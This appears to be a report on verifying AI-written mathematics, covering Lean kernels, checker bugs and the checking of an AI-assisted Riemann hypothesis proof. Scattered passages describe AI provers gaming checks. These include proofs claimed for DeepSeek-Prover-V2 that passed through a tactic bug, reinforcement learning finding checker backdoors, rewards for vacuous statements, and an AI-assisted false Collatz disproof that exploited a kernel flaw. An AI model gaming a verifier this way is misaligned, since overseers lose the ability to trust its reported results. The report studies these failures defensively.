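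For a million points, the formula with 0.014 gives only about 1.2 million pairs, but the result matters because the factor $n^{0.014}$ grows without limit. No single arrangement of points can contradict a claim about growth, so this refutation has no finite witness like Lander and Parkin's four fifth powers. The model's argument used advanced tools from algebraic number theory, which had seemed largely unrelated to the problem.

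OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians. Nine of them, including Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt, Jacob Tsimerman, Melanie Matchett Wood and Sawin, signed a 19-page companion paper. Gowers, a Fields Medalist, called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics". According to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), he also wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's most prestigious journal, he would have recommended it without hesitation. OpenAI's later account, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, says that the company came across the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model and that the disproof has already inspired further work.

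The endorsement of nine specialists is strong evidence that a result is right, and they can also say whether it is important and where its ideas came from. But Korbonits (2026), in *Who Verifies the Verifier*, points out that this took a lot of expert time, with the nine reading an argument of about a hundred pages over a weekend. Experts will do this for a famous 80-year-old problem, but the time they have for such work is fixed, while the number of plausible proofs is growing quickly. Korbonits sees formal proof as the only obvious way to keep up, yet nobody had formalized this proof, and Lean's library had no mature support for the number theory in it.

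The reading did not continue on this scale for long. When noze wrote about a later set of ten results with Lean certificates, the accompanying file listed the review status as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not begun.

### Agents, people and Lean on one result

Anthropic's August 2026 work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function combined model review, expert reading and a formal proof. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all the zeros that determine the distribution of the primes lie on a certain line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised this bound to 67.2%.

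The result was a by-product of an attempt on the hypothesis itself. A staff member who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to try, and it worked through 650 ideas without success. On a second try, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself, called subagents, for a day and a half. They ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and refereed each other's work. Once they had a promising result, Claude had various subagents do four further things:

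- review the proofs,
- search for counterexamples,
- download 54 papers to see whether anyone had already proved the result,
- prove it again from scratch.

These checks cover different risks. The literature search addresses the problem that took Aletheia's team the longest. A new proof is a better test than a second reading because the agent writing it can't just accept the original argument. The numerical checks could reveal a mistake in a formula, but they couldn't test the final claim, because every zero computed so far lies on the line, which is compatible with any lower bound up to 100%.

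But all the subagents were copies of one model, so they could make the same mistakes. Claude recommended that a human number theorist check the work.

Two mathematicians at Anthropic, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the proof, worked out how it related to earlier research and wrote a shorter version for experts. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper at short notice. Goldston was especially well placed to notice a misused theorem because the proof draws heavily on a series of papers he co-wrote. Meanwhile, Claude and Eric Easley, another Anthropic employee, produced a Lean proof, which passed a standard validation tool.

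The Lean proof is the strongest evidence that the theorem is true, because it doesn't depend on a model's or a person's attention to each step. The mathematicians added an explanation that other people can follow and confirmed what was new. The agents' contribution is harder to measure, because approving one result that turned out to be right doesn't show how often such agents would pass a faulty proof. Anthropic didn't report in its announcement how many false results the agents rejected, or whether they approved any.

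### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an internal model, far more than a small group could read in a weekend. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The manuscripts covered number theory, geometry, computer science and other fields, and included progress related to the Riemann hypothesis.

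Some results came with Lean files, while others had only an argument in ordinary language. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for just ten results, and outside mathematicians had no access to the model, so they couldn't ask it to explain an unclear step. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had helped to assemble had asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on closed models. OpenAI followed the group's advice on publication but not this request, arguing that it needs to evaluate its internal models to build better tools for science.

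The first corrections came on 7 October, a day after the release, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and with it a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts, though a revision doesn't necessarily mean the theorem was wrong.

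A sign error is one of the simplest mathematical mistakes, yet this one got through whatever checks OpenAI had made. It also shows why errors in a release like this aren't independent. With 722 manuscripts for 372 groups of results, many papers probably share lemmas or constructions, so one wrong step can invalidate several of them. A verifier that checks each paper separately and assumes cited results are correct would miss the problem in papers that cite the faulty result.

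Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, a lower bound on the share of faulty papers. It counts only errors noticed within one day, when mathematicians had barely begun to review the release. If they had closely read a tenth of the papers by then, and the rest were equally reliable, there would be about 30 faulty papers in all. This estimate is based on only one underlying error, so the real number could easily be several times higher or lower.

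Even if all 372 published results were wrong, OpenAI would have passed wrong results for only about 9% of its 4,000 problems, compared with Aletheia's 22% of unsolved problems ten months earlier. So either OpenAI's checks were much stricter or its model was much less likely to present a wrong proof when it failed to solve a problem. But even a low error rate can produce many false results across 4,000 problems. If the selection had wrongly passed 5% of the problems that the model failed to solve, about 190 of the 372 results would be false. For fewer than ten to be false, the rate would have to be below about 0.3%.

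In the second batch of First Proof, 30 referees spent two days checking 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. At that rate, checking the 722 manuscripts would take around 1,100 days, or about five years of full-time work for one person, and longer if the papers are longer. Many people could share the work, but only a few specialists can judge any one paper. Specialists are also likely to start with the famous problems, so errors in the more obscure papers may take much longer to find.

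## How proof assistants check every step

A proof assistant is a program that checks whether every step in a formal proof follows the rules of logic. It rejects any step that doesn't, whereas a language-model verifier can accept a bad step because it looks plausible. However, a person or an AI system has to write the proof in a formal language and fill in every gap.

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines of code, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). A new proof can cite any of these theorems instead of proving it again.

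### A tiny proof

Every object in Lean has a type. The number 3, for instance, can have the type ℕ, the natural numbers. A mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. If Lean's logic is sound, nobody can construct such an object for a false statement.

The repaired proof that √12 is irrational used the fact that if 3 divides $a^2$, then 3 divides $a$. With Mathlib loaded, this fact and its proof take two lines:

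```
theorem three_dvd (a : ℕ) (h : 3 ∣ a ^ 2) : 3 ∣ a :=
  Nat.Prime.dvd_of_dvd_pow Nat.prime_three h
```

The first line is the statement. It takes any natural number `a` and a proof `h` that 3 divides $a^2$, and the part after the last colon, `3 ∣ a`, is the claim to prove. The second line is the proof. The long name in it refers to a Mathlib theorem, which works like a function. Given a proof that $p$ is prime and a proof that $p$ divides a power of $m$, it returns a proof that $p$ divides $m$.

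The *kernel*, a small program inside Lean that has the final say on every proof, checks this as follows:

1. `Nat.prime_three` is a proof that 3 is prime, so $p$ is 3.
2. `h` is a proof that 3 divides $a^2$, which fits "$p$ divides a power of $m$" if $m$ is $a$.
3. The function therefore returns a proof that 3 divides $a$. This is the type that the statement requires, so the kernel accepts the theorem.

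The false proof made the same inference with 12 in place of 3. Applying this theorem to 12 requires an object of the type "12 is prime", and there isn't one. No other theorem will work either, because the claim fails for $a = 6$.

People rarely write a whole proof object by hand, and mostly use *tactics*, programs that build parts of it automatically. The kernel checks the finished object whatever produced it, so neither a tactic nor a language model that writes Lean code has to be free of mistakes.

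The kernel doesn't check whether a proof is elegant or explanatory. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) points out that a proof can still be valid if it establishes along the way that 2 = 2 and never uses that fact.

### Four questions for AI-written code

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has set out what someone should ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it. His list, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena, is meant above all for code written by AI:

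1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

About 45% of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with some Lean code. When Buzzard wrote his post a month later, nobody had yet worked through all four questions for many of these papers, though he saw no reason to expect failures.

### Formal statements with the wrong meaning

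Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no *positive* whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Buzzard gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like this theorem and compiles without complaint. In ordinary notation it reads:

$$\text{for all } a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N} \text{ with } n \geq 3, \quad a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean compiles it anyway, because a statement doesn't have to be true to compile. A correct version would require $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be greater than 0.

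This mistake is fairly harmless, because no proof of the false statement will ever pass the kernel. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is worse. Suppose someone tried to exclude zero but typed the condition backwards, as $a < 0$. No natural number satisfies that, so the theorem would cover no cases, and a one-line proof would pass every check.

Errors of both kinds occur in practice. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five widely used sets of Lean problems. In one problem, the formal hypotheses contradicted each other, so any conclusion followed from them. Other problems had errors caused by Lean's arithmetic, which gives every operation a value. In Lean, 2/0 is 0, and for natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0. The seemingly obvious claim that $n - 1$ is less than $n$ is therefore false for the natural number $n = 0$.

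The checks produced 4,833 warnings across roughly 10,000 problems. For 398 of them, the program could certify a defect such as a counterexample, contradictory hypotheses or an unsound axiom. These figures count several versions of the same problem sets separately, so they aren't an error rate. But they are high enough to affect an AI system's measured performance. When the researchers corrected 20 defective problems that had been impossible to prove, one model went from solving none of them to solving three.

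*Vacuity* checks look for statements that hold only because their hypotheses contradict each other. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the same proof again. If the proof still compiles, it would work for any conclusion, so the hypotheses are probably contradictory. The researchers added this check after a case about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, two functions used in optics. The formal statement had passed as faithful when translated back into ordinary language, but its hypotheses about the order and completeness of the zeros could not all be true.

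Language models can help find mismatches in meaning, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean still has to make the final decision.

### How much people still have to read

To be sure what a formal statement means, a reader also has to check the definitions it uses. Human experts have vetted the definitions in Mathlib, so a statement that uses only those can be quick to read. A statement from current research may need many definitions that Mathlib lacks.

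The Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, is an extreme case. Buzzard describes a proposed Lean version of the statement alone that needs over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, which doesn't yet define some of the objects involved.

Another case is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in 2026. The file with the statement draws on over 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-written library, but only about 5,600 of them (about 2%) contain definitions that matter for the statement. Checking those lines is far less work than checking the whole proof. Even so, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list.

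He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition had described the wrong group, a real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. However, this reasoning doesn't rule out a definition loose enough to admit extra groups, which would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

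Sometimes the code is about a different result. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader who knew only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

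### From compiling to a valid proof

Very large proofs can be hard to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't vouch for the code until he had seen it compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He ran the code in isolation from the rest of his system because unreviewed code could, for example, delete files.

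Code that compiles may still not contain a proof. The Lean keyword `sorry` tells the program to accept a statement for now without one, and an author can also declare any statement to be an axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a series of increasingly strict checks:

| Check | Main problems it catches |
|---|---|
| Compile the code without errors or warnings | Unfinished steps in the theorem itself |
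| List the axioms that the theorem depends on | Unfinished steps in earlier results, invented axioms |
| Run the stored proofs through the kernel again | Code that adds theorems without having them checked |
| Run a tool called comparator with an independent checker | Deliberate tricks, a changed statement, a bug in only one checker |

To use comparator, a person first writes the intended statement in a trusted file. The tool builds the submitted proof in isolation, confirms that it proves exactly that statement from permitted axioms, and passes it to the kernel and any other chosen checkers. The Lean Language Reference recommends this process for any proof that might be malicious, including AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed.

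AI systems have already benefited from code that compiles without proving its theorem. In versions of Lean before 4.20, the `apply?` tactic could report success when the kernel hadn't accepted the proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, relied on this bug. The bug was outside the kernel, and rechecking each finished proof with the kernel would have exposed it.

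### The kernel bug of July 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help. According to the conjecture, repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, always leads to 1. The disproof was wrong, even though it contained no `sorry` and passed both the Lean kernel and nanoda, an independently written checker.

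Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement that implies every other statement, including both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation. The developers had a fix ready within an hour, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

The bug was in the kernel's handling of *inductive types*, which users define by listing the ways to build their members. A tree, for example, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. When the definition of one inductive type uses another, as the tree's uses the list, the kernel first translates the definition into a simpler form. If a parameter of the definition played no part in building the members, the translation dropped it, and the kernel never checked what the user had put there. Kumar's code hid an invalid expression there. Lean's usual front end would have caught the expression,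 so the code had to send the definition straight to the kernel.

Nanoda did check that place, but an unrelated bug made it wrongly accept the hidden expression. Nanoda's developer had already fixed this bug, but Kumar used a week-old version. He thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had read the report about nanoda. Comparator, the strictest check in the table, was vulnerable too, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges.

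In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson blames a design that puts too much machinery in the kernel. He created Isabelle, a rival proof assistant that doesn't need to store complete proof objects. Supporters of proof objects say that a second program can recheck them. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it has broken down too, and he knew of no case in which such a recheck had caught a soundness error that got past a kernel.

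De Moura, however, reported two days later that an OpenAI system specialized in security had found several more mistakes in the Lean kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. But a later bug produced a false proof that nanoda accepted, according to the Lean Language Reference. A second checker therefore helps, but both checkers can fail on the same proof.

AI systems have so far shown little sign of attacking the kernel on their own initiative. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to. He is concerned that AI has become very good at finding such bugs. For example, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped someone find another kernel bug earlier in July.

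### A checker with its own proof

Breitner responded with *con-leche*, a Lean checker accompanied by a mathematical proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under his close supervision.

The proof interprets Lean in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Each type becomes a set, and each object of that type becomes a member of the set. The type `False` becomes the empty set. The proof shows that this interpretation works for any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible. No valid proof of this kind could exist for a checker with the bug that Kumar exploited.

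The argument assumes that the set theory is consistent. In his assessment of Lean's reliability, Hales, best known for proving the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, cites 1997 work by Benjamin Werner on the same connection. Werner showed how to translate standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. Hales takes this as some reassurance for mathematicians who are used to set theory and wary of Lean's less familiar logic.

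Con-leche still depends on the official Lean kernel, which checked its proof, and on a compiler, where a mistake could make the finished program behave differently from the one in the proof. To reduce the risk from the compiler, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and then proved that the translation follows the same checking method. The same compiler error is very unlikely to affect both versions.

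The extra checking takes little time. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, and one command runs a proof through all of them.

This makes a false proof much less likely to pass, but it doesn't catch a statement that was formalized incorrectly. All the checkers would accept a proof of the version of Fermat's Last Theorem with the condition $a < 0$, because the proof would be valid for the statement as written.

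### Thirteen million lines for Fermat

Until recently, the main reason not to formalize a proof was the labour. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, according to Hales. *Autoformalization*, in which an AI system reads ordinary mathematics and writes the formal version, has quickly changed this. In September 2025, a system from Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem, but it needed human help whenever it got stuck. Six months later, the company announced an autoformalization of a major result on packing spheres in 24 dimensions.

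In September 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its models had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Buzzard compiled the code and ran comparator on it, and describes the result in *FLT* (2026). The proof has over 13.4 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and takes nearly 20 times as long to compile. It closely follows the original 1990s argument. Anthropic's version works only for prime exponents of 17 or more, but other researchers had already formalized a result that covers the smaller odd primes.

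Number theorists already had no real doubts about the theorem, and Buzzard was 99.9% sure of it. He thinks the result mainly shows what autoformalization can now do. If a system can formalize thousands of pages in 11 days, mathematicians may soon be able to have new research formalized as they write it. This could expose papers that rely on facts "known to the experts" that nobody has written down. The cost isn't public. Buzzard has a £1 million grant for his own five-year project on Fermat's Last Theorem, and he wondered whether Anthropic had spent more.

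The size of projects is becoming a problem. De Moura mentions one with over 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion, and says the current way of running external checkers won't work at that scale.

### When the formal and written proofs differ

An autoformalization system can prove the right theorem without following the written argument. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes between two tasks that people call autoformalization. In the easier task, the system is given a formal statement and has to find any proof of it that Lean accepts. In the harder one, it has to translate every definition and argument faithfully. If the written proof contains a false step, a system doing the easier task can prove the theorem without using that step.

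Bastounis and colleagues' main example is OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The proof shows that solutions can "blow up", or become infinite in finite time, if a suitable force acts on the fluid. The researchers show that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. They also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, since the task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This result covers all possible texts, so we can't infer from it how often a system will mistranslate an ordinary paper.

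None of this casts doubt on the theorem, provided that its formal statement is right. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that there now seems to be little doubt about the Navier–Stokes result, even though the written proof is mostly incomprehensible. A mathematician can rely on the Lean proof to know that the theorem is true, but has to check separately any lemma they want to reuse from the written proof.

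### Formalizing one step at a time

A hybrid approach keeps the solution in ordinary language and formalizes individual steps. In *Safe*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tried this on solutions to school and college mathematics problems. For each step, GPT-4o either wrote a Lean statement that would justify it or decided that the step needed no check. Another model then tried up to 16 times to prove the statement.

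In one problem, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the solution gives an original price of $36. The assumptions in the Lean statement are that the sale price is 14.40 and that it equals 0.4 times the original price, and the conclusion to be proved is that the original price is 36. Lean can check the arithmetic, but not whether 0.4 is the right number. If GPT-4o had mistakenly written 0.6, Lean would have confirmed an original price of $24 instead.

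The researchers' test of 43,652 steps shows how much gets lost on the way:

- GPT-4o produced a valid Lean statement for 70.6% of the steps.
- The prover succeeded on 81.2% of those statements, or about 57% of all steps.
- Another language model rated 18.6% of the statements as poor matches for the steps they were meant to check.

A failed proof could mean that the step is wrong, that the translation is wrong, or that the prover wasn't good enough. Safe therefore doesn't reject a solution just because the proof of one step fails. A small neural network turns the pattern of successes and failures into a score, which Safe combines with the score from a process reward model. On a set of 500 competition problems, Safe chose among five solutions by Llama 3.1 and picked one with the right answer 60.0% of the time. The best process reward model alone did so 58.1% of the time, and picking a correct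 solution whenever there was one would have given 70.8%. Safe needs about eight language model calls per step for this small gain.

*StepProof* (2025) breaks proofs into parts that a proof assistant can check sentence by sentence. It succeeded more often than methods that translate the whole proof at once, and small manual edits to the proofs' wording helped further.

Formal checks can also produce training data for process reward models. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025), a model translates a solution into Isabelle. To test the third step, for example, the system puts `sorry` in place of the proof of every other step, so Isabelle checks only the third. A correct inference can then pass even if an earlier step was wrong, as under the "error carried forward" rule. Unlike rollout labels, these labels don't depend on whether another model can finish the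 problem.

Checking each step separately can miss an omitted case. In a complete Lean proof, the kernel requires an object whose type is the whole theorem, and nobody can build one without covering every case.

### Formal proof as a training reward

A model that writes its proofs in Lean can receive a reward of 1 when the kernel accepts a proof and 0 when it doesn't. This extends RLVR to theorems with no final answer. Most of the proofs that language-model verifiers accept for open conjectures are faulty. Lean largely avoids this problem because, if the kernel works and the theorem is stated correctly, every accepted proof is sound, even when few attempts succeed.

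According to De Moura, Axiom's system used Lean to get a perfect score on the 2025 Putnam, and Harmonic's Aristotle used it to get a gold-medal result at the 2025 IMO. He also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that proof assistants must have no back doors, because "reinforcement learning is just so good at finding these backdoors." The stricter checks are therefore more important in training than for a single published proof.

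A kernel can't detect that a formal statement is wrong. A model in training will get the same reward for noticing that a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other as for proving a real theorem. Aristotle solved a formal version of Erdős problem 124, an open problem, but that version was weaker than what Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed until Aristotle found an easy proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that provers are therefore also useful for finding bad statements. When a famous problem suddenly has a very short proof, the statement is the first thing to check.

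Library coverage is another limitation. A model can train only on theorems that someone has stated in Lean, and these cover some areas of mathematics better than others. Liu and colleagues found geometry and combinatorics harder to express than algebra and number theory. AI systems can now write missing definitions, as the Tau Ceti library shows, but people then have to decide whether those definitions are right. Better autoformalization therefore fills some of the gaps in coverage but adds the risk of wrong statements.

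A model also learns nothing from the reward when all its attempts at a theorem fail, whereas a language-model grader can give a higher mark to the attempt that got furthest.

Avigad and colleagues, all experienced formalizers, worry most about code that nobody can use. After Math Inc.'s system formalized a result on sphere packing in eight dimensions, the mathematicians already working on that project tried to clean up its code but found it easier to write their own, still with plenty of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues expect a rushed attempt to formalize all of mathematics to waste money at best, and think it could do lasting damage by discouraging better work.

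This is a strong objection to publishing such code as a permanent library, but a weaker one to using Lean as a reward, since nobody needs to maintain the millions of proofs a model writes during training. The reward could still affect how the model writes afterwards. A kernel accepts a clear 200-line proof and a tangled 20,000-line proof equally, so a reward based only on whether the kernel accepts a proof does not favor readable ones.

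## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and what its checking established

The zeta function gives a complex number $\zeta(s)$ for every complex number $s$ except 1. It is zero at every negative even number, and the Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, states it in terms of primes. The number of primes up to $n$ differs by only roughly $\sqrt{n}$ from what it would be if each whole number $x$ had an independent $1/\ln x$ chance of being prime.

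Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released his proof on 20 November 2026 as about 17.4 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. That is seven times the size of Mathlib, and only one file contained a comment, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. Alpöge released no proof in ordinary language. He first said that a written version ran to over 250,000 pages, but three days later he called that number a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. That was still too long for any referee to read, so all the checking had to be done in Lean.

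### A day of checking

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had published his four questions about AI-written Lean code, and mathematicians now worked through them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of his checks. The times below are all for 20 November and come from his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Check | Finished (UTC) | Running time |
|---|---|---|
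| Compile all 175,187 files | 16:43 | not given |
| Run every file's stored proofs through Lean's kernel again | about 18:17 | not given |
| Check the whole proof with nanoda | 19:05 | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| Check the whole proof with con-leche | 21:19 | 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| Check every file with lean4lean, another independent checker | about 21:55 | not given |

The code compiled without errors. Jay said that compiling it took 21 hours on one large rented server, but Sutherland had finished by the afternoon of the release.

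He then listed the axioms behind the five main theorems and found only Lean's three standard ones, so the proofs had no unfinished steps. The first axiom makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second makes equivalent objects equal once they are grouped together, and the third is the axiom of choice, which mathematicians use routinely.

A release this large could also have altered a definition in Mathlib, so that "zeta function" referred to something easier to work with. Sutherland therefore compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies and found no differences. He also used a separate file that states the five theorems without proofs and imports only Mathlib. Con-leche confirmed that the release proves exactly those statements.

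July's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, so acceptance by con-leche, which has its own soundness proof, is stronger evidence than acceptance by those two. The copy of con-leche that shipped with Lean declined the file because it didn't support one kind of definition that the proof uses. A newer version accepted the whole file. Lean4lean ran out of its allotted steps on five files but accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit.

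When Sutherland last updated this log, at 22:05, two slower checks were still running. One used comparator, the strictest of the standard tools, and the other ran Lean's own kernel on the exported proof, a plain data file of about 62 gigabytes. By 13:55 the next day both checks had passed, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and produced the same export. Malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere with checking the export, because a data file doesn't run anything.

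Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Rubinstein's separate check finished without errors on 21 November. Anthropic's models had therefore helped to find the proof, write it in Lean and test it. The verdicts came from the kernels, not from Claude's opinion of the proof, which would have been a serious weakness. Sutherland published the files and commands, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the test without Claude.

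Aaronson expects the proof to stand. He thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit faults in Lean to prove something false, but he sees no sign of that here. He also points out that several AI results without a Lean certificate had needed retracting by then, but none with one had.

### About twenty lines for people to read

The kernels left one job to people, which was to read the statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a guide that tests each clause of the statements in Lean, counts 19 lines, or 24 with the list of axioms. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version of the classical hypothesis is

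$$\zeta(s) = 0, \quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \ldots\}, \quad s \neq 1 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for every complex number $s$. Without the second condition the statement would be false, because $\zeta(-2) = 0$ and the real part of −2 is not 1/2.

The third condition is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires one, as it does for 2/0. Mathlib's construction, which David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), happens to give about −0.977. Loeffler left the condition out of his first formal statement of the hypothesis and added it after Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero off the line, and the formal hypothesis would have been false regardless of the function's actual zeros. Because the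 value isn't 0, the statements with and without the condition are equivalent, and this can also be proved in Lean.

Loeffler and Stoll's paper came out in July 2025, more than a year before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have worded the statement to suit their argument. Experts also had plenty of time to find fault with the statement.

The release also proves a version of the hypothesis for *Dirichlet L-functions*. These are sums like the one behind the zeta function, but with coefficients that repeat in a fixed cycle. Number theorists use them to study questions such as how many primes end in a given digit. The generalized hypothesis says that every zero with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. The statements for this version come from the release itself, but they use Mathlib's definition of an L-function.

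The word "strictly" matters. Keeping only the odd terms of the zeta function gives one of the simplest L-functions:

$$1 + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{5^s} + \cdots = \left(1 - \frac{1}{2^s}\right)\zeta(s)$$

The sum on the left converges only when the real part of $s$ is above 1, but the right-hand side extends it to other values. The factor in brackets is zero whenever $2^s = 1$, which happens at $s = 2\pi i/\ln 2$, or about $9.06i$, and at every whole multiple of it. These zeros all have real part 0, so a statement that covered real parts "from 0 to 1" would be false. As with the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, no kernel would have accepted a proof of it, so readers mainly had to look for subtle conditions that excluded zeros the hypothesis is about.

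The certificate of 21 November covers only the classical hypothesis, but Sutherland and Rubinstein checked all five theorems, so the evidence that the proofs are valid is equally good for the classical and generalized versions. Rubinstein also explained why the L-function statements mean what number theorists intend. The evidence for this is slightly weaker than for the classical statement, because the L-function statements had not been in Mathlib for others to criticize beforehand. Some mathematicians use the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for larger families of functions, which this proof doesn't cover.

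### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers first tried to shorten the proof by deleting code that the main theorems don't need. Jay reports that this could remove only about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. The final argument was only 6.6% of the code. The rest developed the mathematics it relies on, much of it established theory that Mathlib lacked.

Rewriting the proof worked far better. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a compact version with about 76,000 lines. So most of the original length came from the way Claude and Alpöge had written the proof rather than from the mathematics. A second edition, with explanations for human readers, has around 300,000 lines. The compact version compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary 12-core machine with 24 gigabytes of memory, if Mathlib is already built. The formal proof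 of the Kepler conjecture is more than six times as long as the compact version.

Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the compact version passed all six kernels in the strictest mode of comparator after five hours. Its theorem statements have the same wording as the original's, but it uses a different version of Mathlib, in which some of the underlying definitions have changed. Artificial Wasteland quotes Sutherland as saying that he had not formally checked that the two sets of statements are equivalent. This gap is minor because experts vet Mathlib's definitions in every version.

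### How much mathematicians understand

The argument has three main stages, according to Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026):

1. **A bound on primes.** The proof works with sums over the primes from which it has subtracted the expected size. It shows that certain combinations of these sums stay below about $x^{1/2}$ throughout a range from $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$, and that there are such ranges for arbitrarily large $Y$.
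2. **No zeros to the right.** A zero with real part above 1/2 would make the sums swing too far to respect that bound. So there are none.
3. **No zeros to the left.** Apart from the trivial ones, zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line. A zero to the left would need a partner on the right, where there are none.

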